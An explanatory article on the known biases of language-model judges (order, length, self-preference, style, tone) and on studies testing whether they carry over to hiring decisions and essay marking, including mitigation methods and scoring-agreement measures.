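# Whether the known biases of language-model judges carry over when they assess people

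## Language models as judges, and what carrying over means

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score, compare or rank pieces of work. Developers first used LLM judges to grade chatb
answers, and researchers soon found that the judges favoured some answers because of their position in the prompt, their length or their style, or because a model had written them. Employers, schools and scientific conferences now use the same kind of model to screen applicants, mark essays, score interviews and review papers. Most of the early evidence of bias concerns text that models wrote, so whether the same biases affect assessments of people is a separate question.

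### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no special training. Someone writes a prompt containing an instruction, the question and the work to be judged, and the model replies with a verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff used a typical prompt. They told the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers and to weigh their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation and ends with the letter of the answer it judges better, which a program then extracts.

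The criteria make up the rubric. With a loose prompt, the judge only has to say which answer is better overall, while with a stricter one it must mark each criterion separately. In one condition of *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the judges marked accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 alongside their verdict.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two items together and picks the better one. In single-item scoring, it marks each item alone. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. For example, 100 applicants would make 4,950 pairs but need only 100 single marks. They add that single marks can miss small differences and tend to shift when the user switches to another judge model.

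Zheng and colleagues turned to LLM judges because chatbot answers are hard to grade in any other way. An open-ended question has no single correct answer for a program to check, and older measures that count the words shared with a reference text work badly. Human raters are slow and expensive. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, and GPT-4 gave written reasons for them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, scored 2,000 chatbot answers with two judge models for $77.81, and put the price of human annotation at $5,000 to $7,500.

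High agreement still leaves room for bias. A judge can agree with people on the many easy pairs and decide the close ones by something irrelevant. Four such tendencies matter most here:

- Position bias is a preference for an item because of its place in the prompt. A judge picks the first of two answers, and picks the other one once they have swapped places.
- Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text beyond what its content earns. A judge raises the mark of a five-point list after someone has repeated each point in other words.
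- Self-preference is a judge's preference for text it wrote itself over text of equal quality from another source. GPT-4 rates its own summary of a news story above an equally good one by a journalist.
- Style bias is a preference for a manner of expression that is irrelevant to the quality under assessment. A judge prefers an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain paragraphs.

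The first measurements are now mainly of historical interest. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list in front of it. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. The evidence on self-preference was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers.

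A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied self-preference on summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other sources with 73.5% accuracy. Order still had a strong effect. The three models reversed their preference in 25%, 58% and 89% of cases respectively when the two summaries swapped places, so the researchers had to average over both orders.

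### When a preference is a bias

A judge is biased if its score changes when an irrelevant feature of a text changes but the quality doesn't. If s(x) is the score the judge gives text x, and x′ is the same text with only that feature changed, the bias is the average of s(x′) − s(x) over many texts, which is zero for an unbiased judge. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. In pairwise comparison, the equivalent measure is the share of verdicts that change. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *BIASSCOPE*. They altered one feature of the worse answer and checked whether the judge then made more errors.

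A shift in verdicts has to be systematic to count as bias, since a judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the rate of these changes. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed about 15 of 100 verdicts when two answers swapped places and about 9 of 100 when the prompt stayed the same, which leaves a position effect of about 6 in 100.

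An invented example shows why a judge's preference for a longer text does not by itself prove length bias. Two applicants describe an improvement they made at work. The first writes: "I rearranged our stockroom, and orders went out faster." The second writes: "I rearranged our stockroom by how often each item sold. Packing time fell from nine minutes to six, and I trained two colleagues to keep the system going." A judge prefers the second text, which is about three times as long. This is not evidence of length bias, because the second text also reports a method, a measured result and some training. A better test pads the first text without adding a fact: "I took the initiative to rearrange our stockroom, which needed rearranging, and as a result of the new arrangement our orders went out faster than they had before." If the judge gives this version a higher mark than the original, it has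 a length bias.

The same mistake is easy to make with self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competing one in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Only the difference between its own ranking and theirs can count as self-preference, and that difference was about one place out of eight. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors, but this was still about a third of a place higher than the other judges ranked it.

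Panickssery and colleagues found a way to separate bias from quality without human ratings. If two models compare the same pair of summaries, one written by each model, and both judge fairly, their preferences for their own work should add up to 1. The sums were above 1, so at least one judge in each pair must have been biased toward its own work. This argument does not extend to the human-written summaries, because no human judged those comparisons. The models' preference for their own summaries over human ones, the strongest in the study, could therefore partly reflect weaker human summaries.

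A judge can also seem to prefer its own answers when a question is hard and it is unsure which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had itself answered wrongly or poorly, and measured how readily it still voted for its own answer over a better one. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model, the judges often voted for that too. This uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in four earlier set-ups, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance once it was taken into account.

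### What current judges do

The best evidence on how judges have changed comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who took their tests from the catalogue of twelve judge biases in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In each pair of answers, one was known to be better. The figures below give the number of verdicts per 100 that changed, beyond chance.

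| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone added to either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias has almost disappeared from these five judges. Soumik reported the same for five models from 2024 and 2025, but on a weaker test. Its two answers were identical, and Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges call identical answers a tie. Other results show that some models still have the bias. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral on the same task. *PRIMEAPE*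 (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose judges include several older and smaller models, found a lean towards the first answer on every criterion and in every language. Lukassen and colleagues also found position bias in the eight typed decision models they tested. These are cheap models that output a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, and swapping the order changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts.

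Length bias no longer runs in the same direction for every judge. Soumik paired answers with longer versions that added only filler, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter text from the share for the longer one, so a positive score means the judge favoured the padded version. Three models favoured padding: Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 (+0.40 and +0.24). Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly against it, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral, at −0.04. All five still chose a full answer over a cut-off one in 88 to 100% of cases. The 2026 judges penalise filler more than Claude Sonnet 4 does. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%.

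Longer answers still do well outside such controlled tests. Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places better out of eight. Those answers also differed in content, so the longer ones may have ranked better because they contained more information, as in the stockroom example. *PRIMEAPE* comes closer to showing a bias because it used human ratings as a check. When people called a pair a tie but the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

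Style now affects verdicts more than position or length does. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Readability does not seem to explain this. Two human annotators, admittedly a small sample, chose the markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73 to 97%.

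Emotional tone has an even larger effect on the newest models. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median 2026 judge picked it only 30% of the time, down from 97%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same way changed almost nothing, which means the judges penalise emotion. How much of this is bias remains uncertain, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

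All eight judges in the study by Ansari and colleagues showed self-preference. They ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own almost three places higher. The result hardly changed when the researchers removed the rubric. Yang and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing only answers that two other models had marked as practically equal, such as two sets of instructions for cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. Some models favoured their own text and others marked it down, and more capable models were no fairer. However, Lai and colleagues, who searched for biases of every kind, found fewer in larger models, with 48 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and 19 in the largest.

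### When the text stands for a person

When a language model judges a chatbot's answer, it assesses the text itself. When it judges an application, an essay or an interview transcript, it uses the text to assess something about a person, such as their ability to do a job. This difference affects which features of the text are irrelevant. Padding makes a chatbot's answer worse for any reader, but in a cover letter it may be relevant when an employer is hiring a press officer and irrelevant when the job is welding. Applications also carry social information that a chatbot's answer lacks. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that LLM ratings in peer review vary with the author's affiliation and seniority.

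The correct verdict on a person is seldom known, so accuracy is hard to measure. An employer, for example, learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Lukassen and colleagues could count errors because each of their pairs came with a reference, and they warn that their results may not hold for judgments without one. Counterfactual pairs can still be used when the correct verdict is unknown, because they require only that both versions of an applicant deserve the same mark.

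Human marks are an imperfect substitute for the truth because they are biased too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human labels inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who supplied them. A model that agrees with an experienced recruiter may be accurate or may share the recruiter's prejudices, and we can't tell which from the rate of agreement.

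Finally, applicants may have used a model to write. Self-preference, which distorts comparisons between chatbots, could then favour applicants who used the same model as the employer over those who used a different one or wrote unaided. Many people also draft a letter themselves and let a chatbot polish it, so a letter may be only partly the model's work.

### What counts as carrying over

A bias carries over if it appears, in the same direction, when the judge assesses people's work. To show this, a study has to make the same change to a person's text that earlier studies made to a model's text, while holding the person's qualifications constant. Padding a cover letter in an experiment meets this standard, but finding that successful applicants wrote longer letters does not, because those applicants may have had more to report.

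The bias in a judgment depends as much on the model as on the text it judges. Several 2026 models show little position bias when they judge chatbot answers, so a hiring experiment that finds little position bias in 2026 models does not show that job applications are less prone to it. A fair comparison between the two tasks uses the same model, or at least models of the same generation.

Such a comparison can come out in four ways. The bias may carry over at roughly its old strength. It may weaken, possibly to nothing. It may reverse, so that a feature that used to raise marks now lowers them. Or it may change form, so that the feature still affects marks but in a way the original test would miss. For instance, a judge that scores applicants one at a time has no first and second answer to choose between, but its marks could still drift with the order in which the files arrive. How a result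 is classified depends on the judge's original bias. If longer cover letters earned higher marks with no added content, that would be carry-over for Llama 3.3-70B, which favours padded chatbot answers, and a reversal for Claude Sonnet 4, which is slightly biased against them.

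## The order in which candidates are shown

Position bias is the simplest of the four biases to test when models assess people, because changing the order of two applicants changes nothing about the applicants themselves. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, ran such a test on 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Rozado designed the study to measure gender bias, but the order of the two applicants affected the models' choices more than gender did.

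### Choosing between two CVs

Between them, thirteen of the models first wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. For each job description, all 22 models then received two CVs from the right profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose which applicant was better qualified. They also received the same pair with the names swapped. Of the 30,800 requests (22 models × 70 professions × 10 job descriptions × 2 name assignments), 30,690 produced a usable answer.

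The models chose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. Neither place held better CVs on average, so an unbiased model would have chosen each place equally often. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured first place, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured second. Rozado also varied the names and labels on the CVs:

| Difference between the two applicants | Chosen more often | Share of choices |
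|---|---|---|
| Place in the prompt | First-listed applicant | 63.5% |
| Gendered name plus a gender field | Woman | 58.9% |
| Gendered name only | Woman | 56.9% |
| Pronouns beside one of the names | Applicant with pronouns | 53.0% |
| "Candidate A" or "Candidate B" in place of names | Candidate A | 52.3% |

All 22 models preferred the women. When their choices were pooled, they preferred women in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. In the test with neutral labels, the man was always "Candidate A". When Rozado alternated the labels, the models chose men and women equally often, which confirms that they had reacted to the letter A rather than to any trace of gender in the CVs.

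The gender gap nearly vanished when the models marked each CV alone on a scale from 1 to 10. Women's CVs still scored higher, but only by 0.09 standard deviations, and the difference was not significant for any individual model. Forcing a model to choose between two similar CVs can turn a negligible difference in marks into a visible difference in how often women's and men's CVs are chosen.

Favoring the first item can also hide part of another preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the example of a model that automatically picks the first of two texts in 80% of cases and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. When each text is shown first equally often, the model picks model-written texts only 58% of the time. Accounting for this effect changes Rozado's result slightly. If the models had automatically picked the first applicant in 27% of cases and ignored order in the rest, they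 would have picked the first applicant 63.5% of the time overall, and women in about 59% of the cases where order played no part.

### Why close pairs suffer most

Being shown second could make the better of two applicants the likely loser. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so Rozado's 63.5% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.635/0.365) = 0.55. Suppose that being shown first adds 0.55 to an applicant's log-odds and being shown second subtracts 0.55. An applicant who would win 60% of the time without any order effect has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Being shown first raises this to 0.96, a 72% chance of winning, and being shown second lowers it to −0.15, a 46% chance.

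| Chance of winning with no order effect | In first place | In second place | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 37% | 27 |
| 60% | 72% | 46% | 26 |
| 80% | 87% | 70% | 18 |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | 5 |

The bonus is the same in every row, but it changes far fewer outcomes when one applicant is clearly better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) similarly reports that position bias in judging chatbot answers varies with the gap in quality between the two answers. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, so 63.5% probably overstates the effect in a mixed pool of applicants. It may be about right for a final shortlist, where applicants tend to be alike. Choosing the slightly weaker of two similar finalists does the employer little harm, but it denies the stronger one the job.

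*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B pick the first applicant only when they have no preference, which might be as harmless as tossing a coin. The test varied temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, while at 1 its repeated answers differ enough to reveal a weak preference. Suppose a model rates one CV at 5 and another at 5.1, and being shown first adds 0.2. At temperature 0 the model picks whichever CV comes first, so it seems to have no preference, but at temperature 1 it picks the higher-rated CV more often across the two orders.

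Yin and colleagues found such hidden preferences. In one case, order decided which CV a model chose at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other, so order had overridden the model's own preference. Order also had a larger effect than gender in all three models. GPT-4o-mini chose the applicant in the position it favoured 93.6% of the time when the two applicants had the same gender and 92.8% of the time when their genders differed. These rates are much higher than Rozado's, partly because Yin and colleagues deliberately picked CVs that were hard to rank.

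### First place does not always win

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the position that models favoured depended on how good the applicants were. All three models favoured the first of two strong CVs and the second of two weak ones, though the quality level at which the preference switched differed between models. With three CVs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the middle one at three of the four quality levels.

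The effect of order also depends on the kind of decision. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gave 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a choice between two people in 24 situations. When the chosen person stood to gain something, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, the models chose the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. When the chosen person stood to lose, as in a layoff or an eviction, order had little or no effect. A habit of naming the first person would have led the models to choose that person more often for these losses, while a better impression of the first person would have led them to do so less often. Both tendencies may be present and cancel out. It is also possible that files about layoffs and evictions make everyone look weak, and that weak candidates gain less from being listed first.

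In a newer audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), all four models showed the opposite bias, picking the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. When the models ranked four candidates shown in each of the 24 possible orders, their rankings also depended on the order.

Position bias carries over in at least one model, GPT-4o. It often changed its verdict on chatbot answers when their order was swapped, and it was among the 21 models that favoured Rozado's first-listed applicant. Soumik found almost no position bias in GPT-4o, but allowed ties, which Rozado did not. The evidence for 2026 models is less clear. Several show little position bias on chatbot answers, so Rozado's 63.5% is probably out of date as an estimate for the best current models, but the November audit is a reason not to assume that the bias has gone away in hiring.

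Language models wrote Rozado's CVs, but this matters less for the order result than for other results, because an especially polished CV was as likely to be shown second as first. But real CVs vary more in layout and quality, and larger differences in quality should weaken the order effect.

### Long lists of applicants

Employers often have far more than two applicants. Having a language model read thousands of résumés repeatedly is too expensive, so a cheaper program usually makes a first selection. In *ConFit v3* (2026), for instance, a program that compares texts numerically picks 20 résumés for a job, and a language model then reorders them.

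Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, measured how an applicant's position in such a list affects their ranking, using real résumés and job postings from a recruitment platform. Each list held one résumé that a recruiter had approved for the job and 14 random others, and they tested the approved résumé in all 15 places. ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, ranked it well when it came first, much worse further down, and slightly better again at the end. The much larger GLM-4-Plus was more accurate overall, but it also did better at both ends than in the middle. Most of the 14 competitors were presumably poor matches, so a real shortlist would be harder to rank.

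Part of the explanation is that, in most language models, the connection between two pieces of text tends to weaken as more text comes between them. The résumés on this platform averaged 1,214 tokens, or word pieces, so about 17,000 tokens separated the job posting from the fifteenth résumé. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, since résumés shown last did better than those shown in the middle.

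Labels matter as well. After Du and Liu trained ChatGLM3-6B on lists of résumés, it appeared to favour the first résumé in each list. That advantage disappeared when they shuffled the labels so that the first résumé was no longer always "A". The model had learned to favour the letter, a stronger version of the preference for "Candidate A" in Rozado's study.

Experiments on other material suggest that having many options to choose from can itself reduce accuracy. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models between 5 and 160 possible answers to questions, including medical ones. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and a correct answer was less likely to displace an early favourite if it came late in the list. Adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text did not produce the same decline, so prompt length was not the main cause.

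Typed decision models are also sensitive to order. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, counted how often a model stayed correct in every order they tried. By this standard, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Some of that drop occurred because they tried longer lists in more orders, which gave the model more chances to fail. Newer models can be much less sensitive. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), shuffling lists of up to 100 search results lowered ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.130 for Perplexity's v1.2 model and by 0.049 for v1.3.

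### A third candidate who should not matter

The choice between two applicants can also depend on who else is in the list. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire a nurse. The job required clinical decision-making and patient care, and both counted equally. The candidates had the following experience:

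| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidates A and B are equally strong overall, and C is worse than A in both skills. The models chose A more often when C was in the list than when they had only A and B to choose from, although adding C gives no reason to prefer A to B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and they call the inferior candidate a decoy. The effect appeared in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, and it was larger on average with GPT-4. For mechanical engineers, the sixth occupation, GPT-4 showed the effect only after the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the candidate it was meant to help. Warning the models about decoys in the prompt did not remove the effect.

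This is separate from position bias, since Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choices over all six orders of the three candidates. The effect could arise by accident if an applicant's old CV stays on file beside a newer and better one. An applicant could also create it on purpose by sending a second, weaker application under another name. But the candidates in the experiment were described by little more than two numbers each, and both models are old, so the size of the effect with full CVs and current models is uncertain.

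### Repairs and what they cost

The standard way to correct for order when a model compares two candidates is to ask it twice, swapping the order the second time. One version, which Soumik tested, keeps a verdict only if both answers agree and otherwise declares a tie. In the illustration above, where one applicant deserves to win 60% of the time, the two answers would disagree in about half of cases if each were an independent draw, and the employer would need another way to decide those cases. Averaging the applicant's chances of winning in the two orders, 72% and 46%, gives 59%, close to the original 60%.

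Averaging over both orders works less well when the bias is very strong. If a model always picks the first applicant, each applicant wins once and the average is a draw, even if the model has a weak preference for one of them. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend asking many times in both orders at a higher temperature. Showing each pair once in random order takes fewer queries, but chance then decides who gets the unfair advantage. It is still better than alphabetical order, which would put the same people late in every list.

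The number of possible orders rises very quickly with the number of applicants. Two applicants have 2 possible orders, four have 24, and fifteen have about 1.3 trillion. A common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each applicant occupies each place once, which takes 15 runs for 15 applicants. Another is to shuffle the list at random. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the gap between a small model's average accuracy and its accuracy across all tested orders was 10.4 percentage points. Averaging over two random orders cut the gap to 7.0 points, four to 5.0 and eight to 3.5, so each doubling of the number of orders reduced it by less. With 160 options, Lin and colleagues raised accuracy by about 20 points by combining shuffled lists, and by a similar amount by selecting in rounds among small groups.

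A fixed correction for each position would take far less computation, but it barely helped. Liu and colleagues tried two such corrections, and one of them widened the gap to 12.5 points. They concluded that most of the order effect varied from question to question. The constant bonus of 0.55 in the illustration is therefore only an average, and subtracting it from every first-listed applicant's score would overcorrect some decisions and undercorrect others. Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably remove the bias either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning increased the position bias of three small open models and reversed it in a fourth.

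Redesigning the model can remove the effect of order. Du and Liu numbered the tokens of each résumé as if it came directly after the job posting, and let the résumés interact only through a few tokens each. The difference between the best and worst place for the approved résumé fell from 0.21 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues blocked all interaction between options while the model read them, which made its choices completely independent of order without significantly reducing average accuracy. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

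Such an employer can score each applicant in a separate prompt, which removes both the order of the list and any decoys. This can also take fewer tokens than shuffling. With the average text lengths in Du and Liu's data, and excluding instructions and replies, scoring 15 applicants separately takes about 23,500 tokens, while reading the list once takes about 18,600. Reading the list in two orders therefore takes more tokens than separate scoring, and a full rotation takes about twelve times as many as separate scoring. Separate scoring was modestly less accurate on these résumés. GLM-4-Plus put the approved résumé first for 62% of jobs, compared with 68% when it was given the whole list.

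Each score has to come from a separate prompt. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) examined models that read several texts together and score each one. When the researchers reordered the texts, the sets that passed a fixed threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. Separate scoring also cannot remove the effect of order within a single application, such as whether strengths or weaknesses come first.

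### Order effects in people

Psychologists have long documented that people tend to prefer the first and last options, including in research on job interviews, as Yin and colleagues note. The usual explanations involve limits of memory and mental shortcuts, which do not easily account for a switch from favoring the first candidate to favoring the second as the candidates get weaker. Yin and colleagues know of no human studies that report this switch or the preference for the middle of three candidates.

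A direct comparison on a different task suggests that models can be far more sensitive to order than people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on gender and professions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, varying whether the man or the woman came first. Order had no significant effect on about 600 human participants. The effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.002 for the people, 0.116 for Claude and 0.269 for GPT-4o. The participants were not recruiters and made no hiring decisions, so this does not show that order affects recruiters as little. Testing that would require giving recruiters the same pairs of CVs used to test models, with half of the recruiters seeing each order.

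The attraction effect, by contrast, is well established in human hiring. Valkanova and Yordanov trace the evidence to a 1996 experiment in which people chose among three candidates based on their interviews and past work. A later study found the effect even when assessors watched the candidates on video and saw no numerical ratings.

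## Length of answers and use of the marking scale

Marking each piece of work in its own prompt removes the effect of order but would not remove a length bias. In a comparison from November 2026, models gave long essays lower marks than people did, and short essays higher marks. This is the reverse of the preference several models show for padded chatbot answers.

### Marks and word counts

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) used 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. Human markers had given each essay a single mark from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, marked the essays one at a time with the official rubric in the prompt. Four proprietary Claude models marked only the first 50, so the length results come from the open-weight models alone.

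The human marks rose more steeply with length than the median model's did. The rank correlation between marks and word counts (1 if longer essays always scored higher, 0 if there were no such tendency) was 0.73 for the human markers. Among the models, the median was 0.42 and the highest was 0.51. The median model marked the shortest fifth of essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points higher than the human markers did, and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points lower.

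The models still gave longer essays higher marks, so length bias is reversed here only relative to the human markers. The average human mark rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of essays to 4.07 in the longest. Adding the errors above to these averages gives about 2.4 and 3.3 for the median model.

Even that reversal depends on the essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared human marks with those of Llama 3.1-70B, a model from 2024, on three collections:

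| Essays | Judge | Human marks and length | Model marks and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, American pupils (sample of 1,000) | 18 models, median | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| ASAP 2.0, American pupils | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS, learners of English as a foreign language | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, English language learners | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The first row uses rank correlations and the others use ordinary ones, but the pattern is clear enough: the human figures run from 0.18 to 0.73 and the model figures only from 0.33 to 0.47. Whether a model seems to undervalue or overvalue length therefore depends more on the human markers than on the model. The rubric may explain part of this, because markers in ELLIPSE give separate marks for traits such as grammar and vocabulary, which a pupil can show in a short text.

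The correlation between marks and essay length also depends on the topic. On ASAP 2.0 essays about driverless cars, it was 0.77 for people and 0.37 for the median model. On essays about car-free cities, it was 0.60 and 0.52.

At universities, human marks may barely follow length. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a project led by the University of Cambridge, compared marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks on 761 psychology essays. The models gave longer essays higher marks, while length had almost no relation to the human marks. The effect was small, and range of vocabulary predicted the models' combined marks better than length did. *MMReview* (2025) found a similar difference in peer review, where models' scores rose more with manuscript length than human reviewers' scores did.

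### Crowding in the middle of the scale

A correlation shows whether two markers put essays in a similar order, but they can agree on the order and still give very different marks. Rangel and Davalos therefore used quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement in essay scoring. For each pair of marks, O(i, j) is the number of essays that the human markers gave i and the model gave j. E(i, j) is the number to expect if the model had handed out the same set of marks at random. Each gap carries a penalty that grows with its square:

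w(i, j) = (i − j)² / 25

kappa = 1 − [sum of w(i, j) × O(i, j)] / [sum of w(i, j) × E(i, j)]

The penalty is 0.04 for a one-point gap, 0.16 for a two-point gap, and 1 for a gap between 1 and 6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance matters a great deal with these essays, because a program that gave every essay a 3 would match the human mark exactly on 37% of them and come within one point on 85%, yet its kappa would be 0.

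Human markers' agreement with one another on this collection is 0.745, and the usual minimum for automated scoring in practice is 0.70. The open-weight models' agreement with human markers ranged from 0.268 to 0.604, and larger or newer models did not do reliably better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, but these results come from only 50 essays, and the 95% interval for Fable runs from 0.59 to 0.85. The best current models may already agree with human markers about as well as the markers agree with each other.

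Most of the shortfall among the open-weight models comes from score compression, the crowding of marks into the middle of the scale. Their marks were 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for human markers. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that people marked 1. Human markers gave 72 essays a 5 or 6, and the median model gave the matching mark to only 3% of them.

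Compression differs from severity, which is a tendency to mark consistently too low. Kimi-K2.6's average mark was only 0.01 below the human average, yet it compressed its marks as much as the others. Twelve of the 18 models were harsher than the human markers on average and six were more lenient, with averages from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 too high. Severity also varies with the trait being marked. When the prompt only named the traits, Llama 3.1-70B marked grammar about a point too low on the five-point ELLIPSE scale, but cohesion only 0.12 too low.

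A school can correct severity by adding a constant to every mark, and it may need very few human-marked essays to detect that severity. Kucia and colleagues could detect it with five essays for most combinations of model, trait and prompt on ELLIPSE. Adding a constant doesn't correct compression, because the weakest essays need lower marks and the strongest need higher ones.

Models' marks for university essays are also crowded together. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that, on average, every model gave several points less than examiners to an essay they had marked 75 out of 100, and several points more to one they had marked 50. The spread of the models' marks was between 0.47 and 0.82 of the human spread, depending on the model and university. The team tried prompts that described the expected distribution of marks, but even with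 the best prompts the marks were still compressed. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* also found that marks on university work were compressed, and that they were higher on average than those human markers gave.

Consulting several models doesn't help much, because they err in the same direction. OpRaise found a kappa above 0.74 between each pair of its models, but only 0.33 to 0.61 between their combined marks and the examiners' marks. In the school study, taking the median of the three best models gave 0.594, slightly less than the best model achieved alone.

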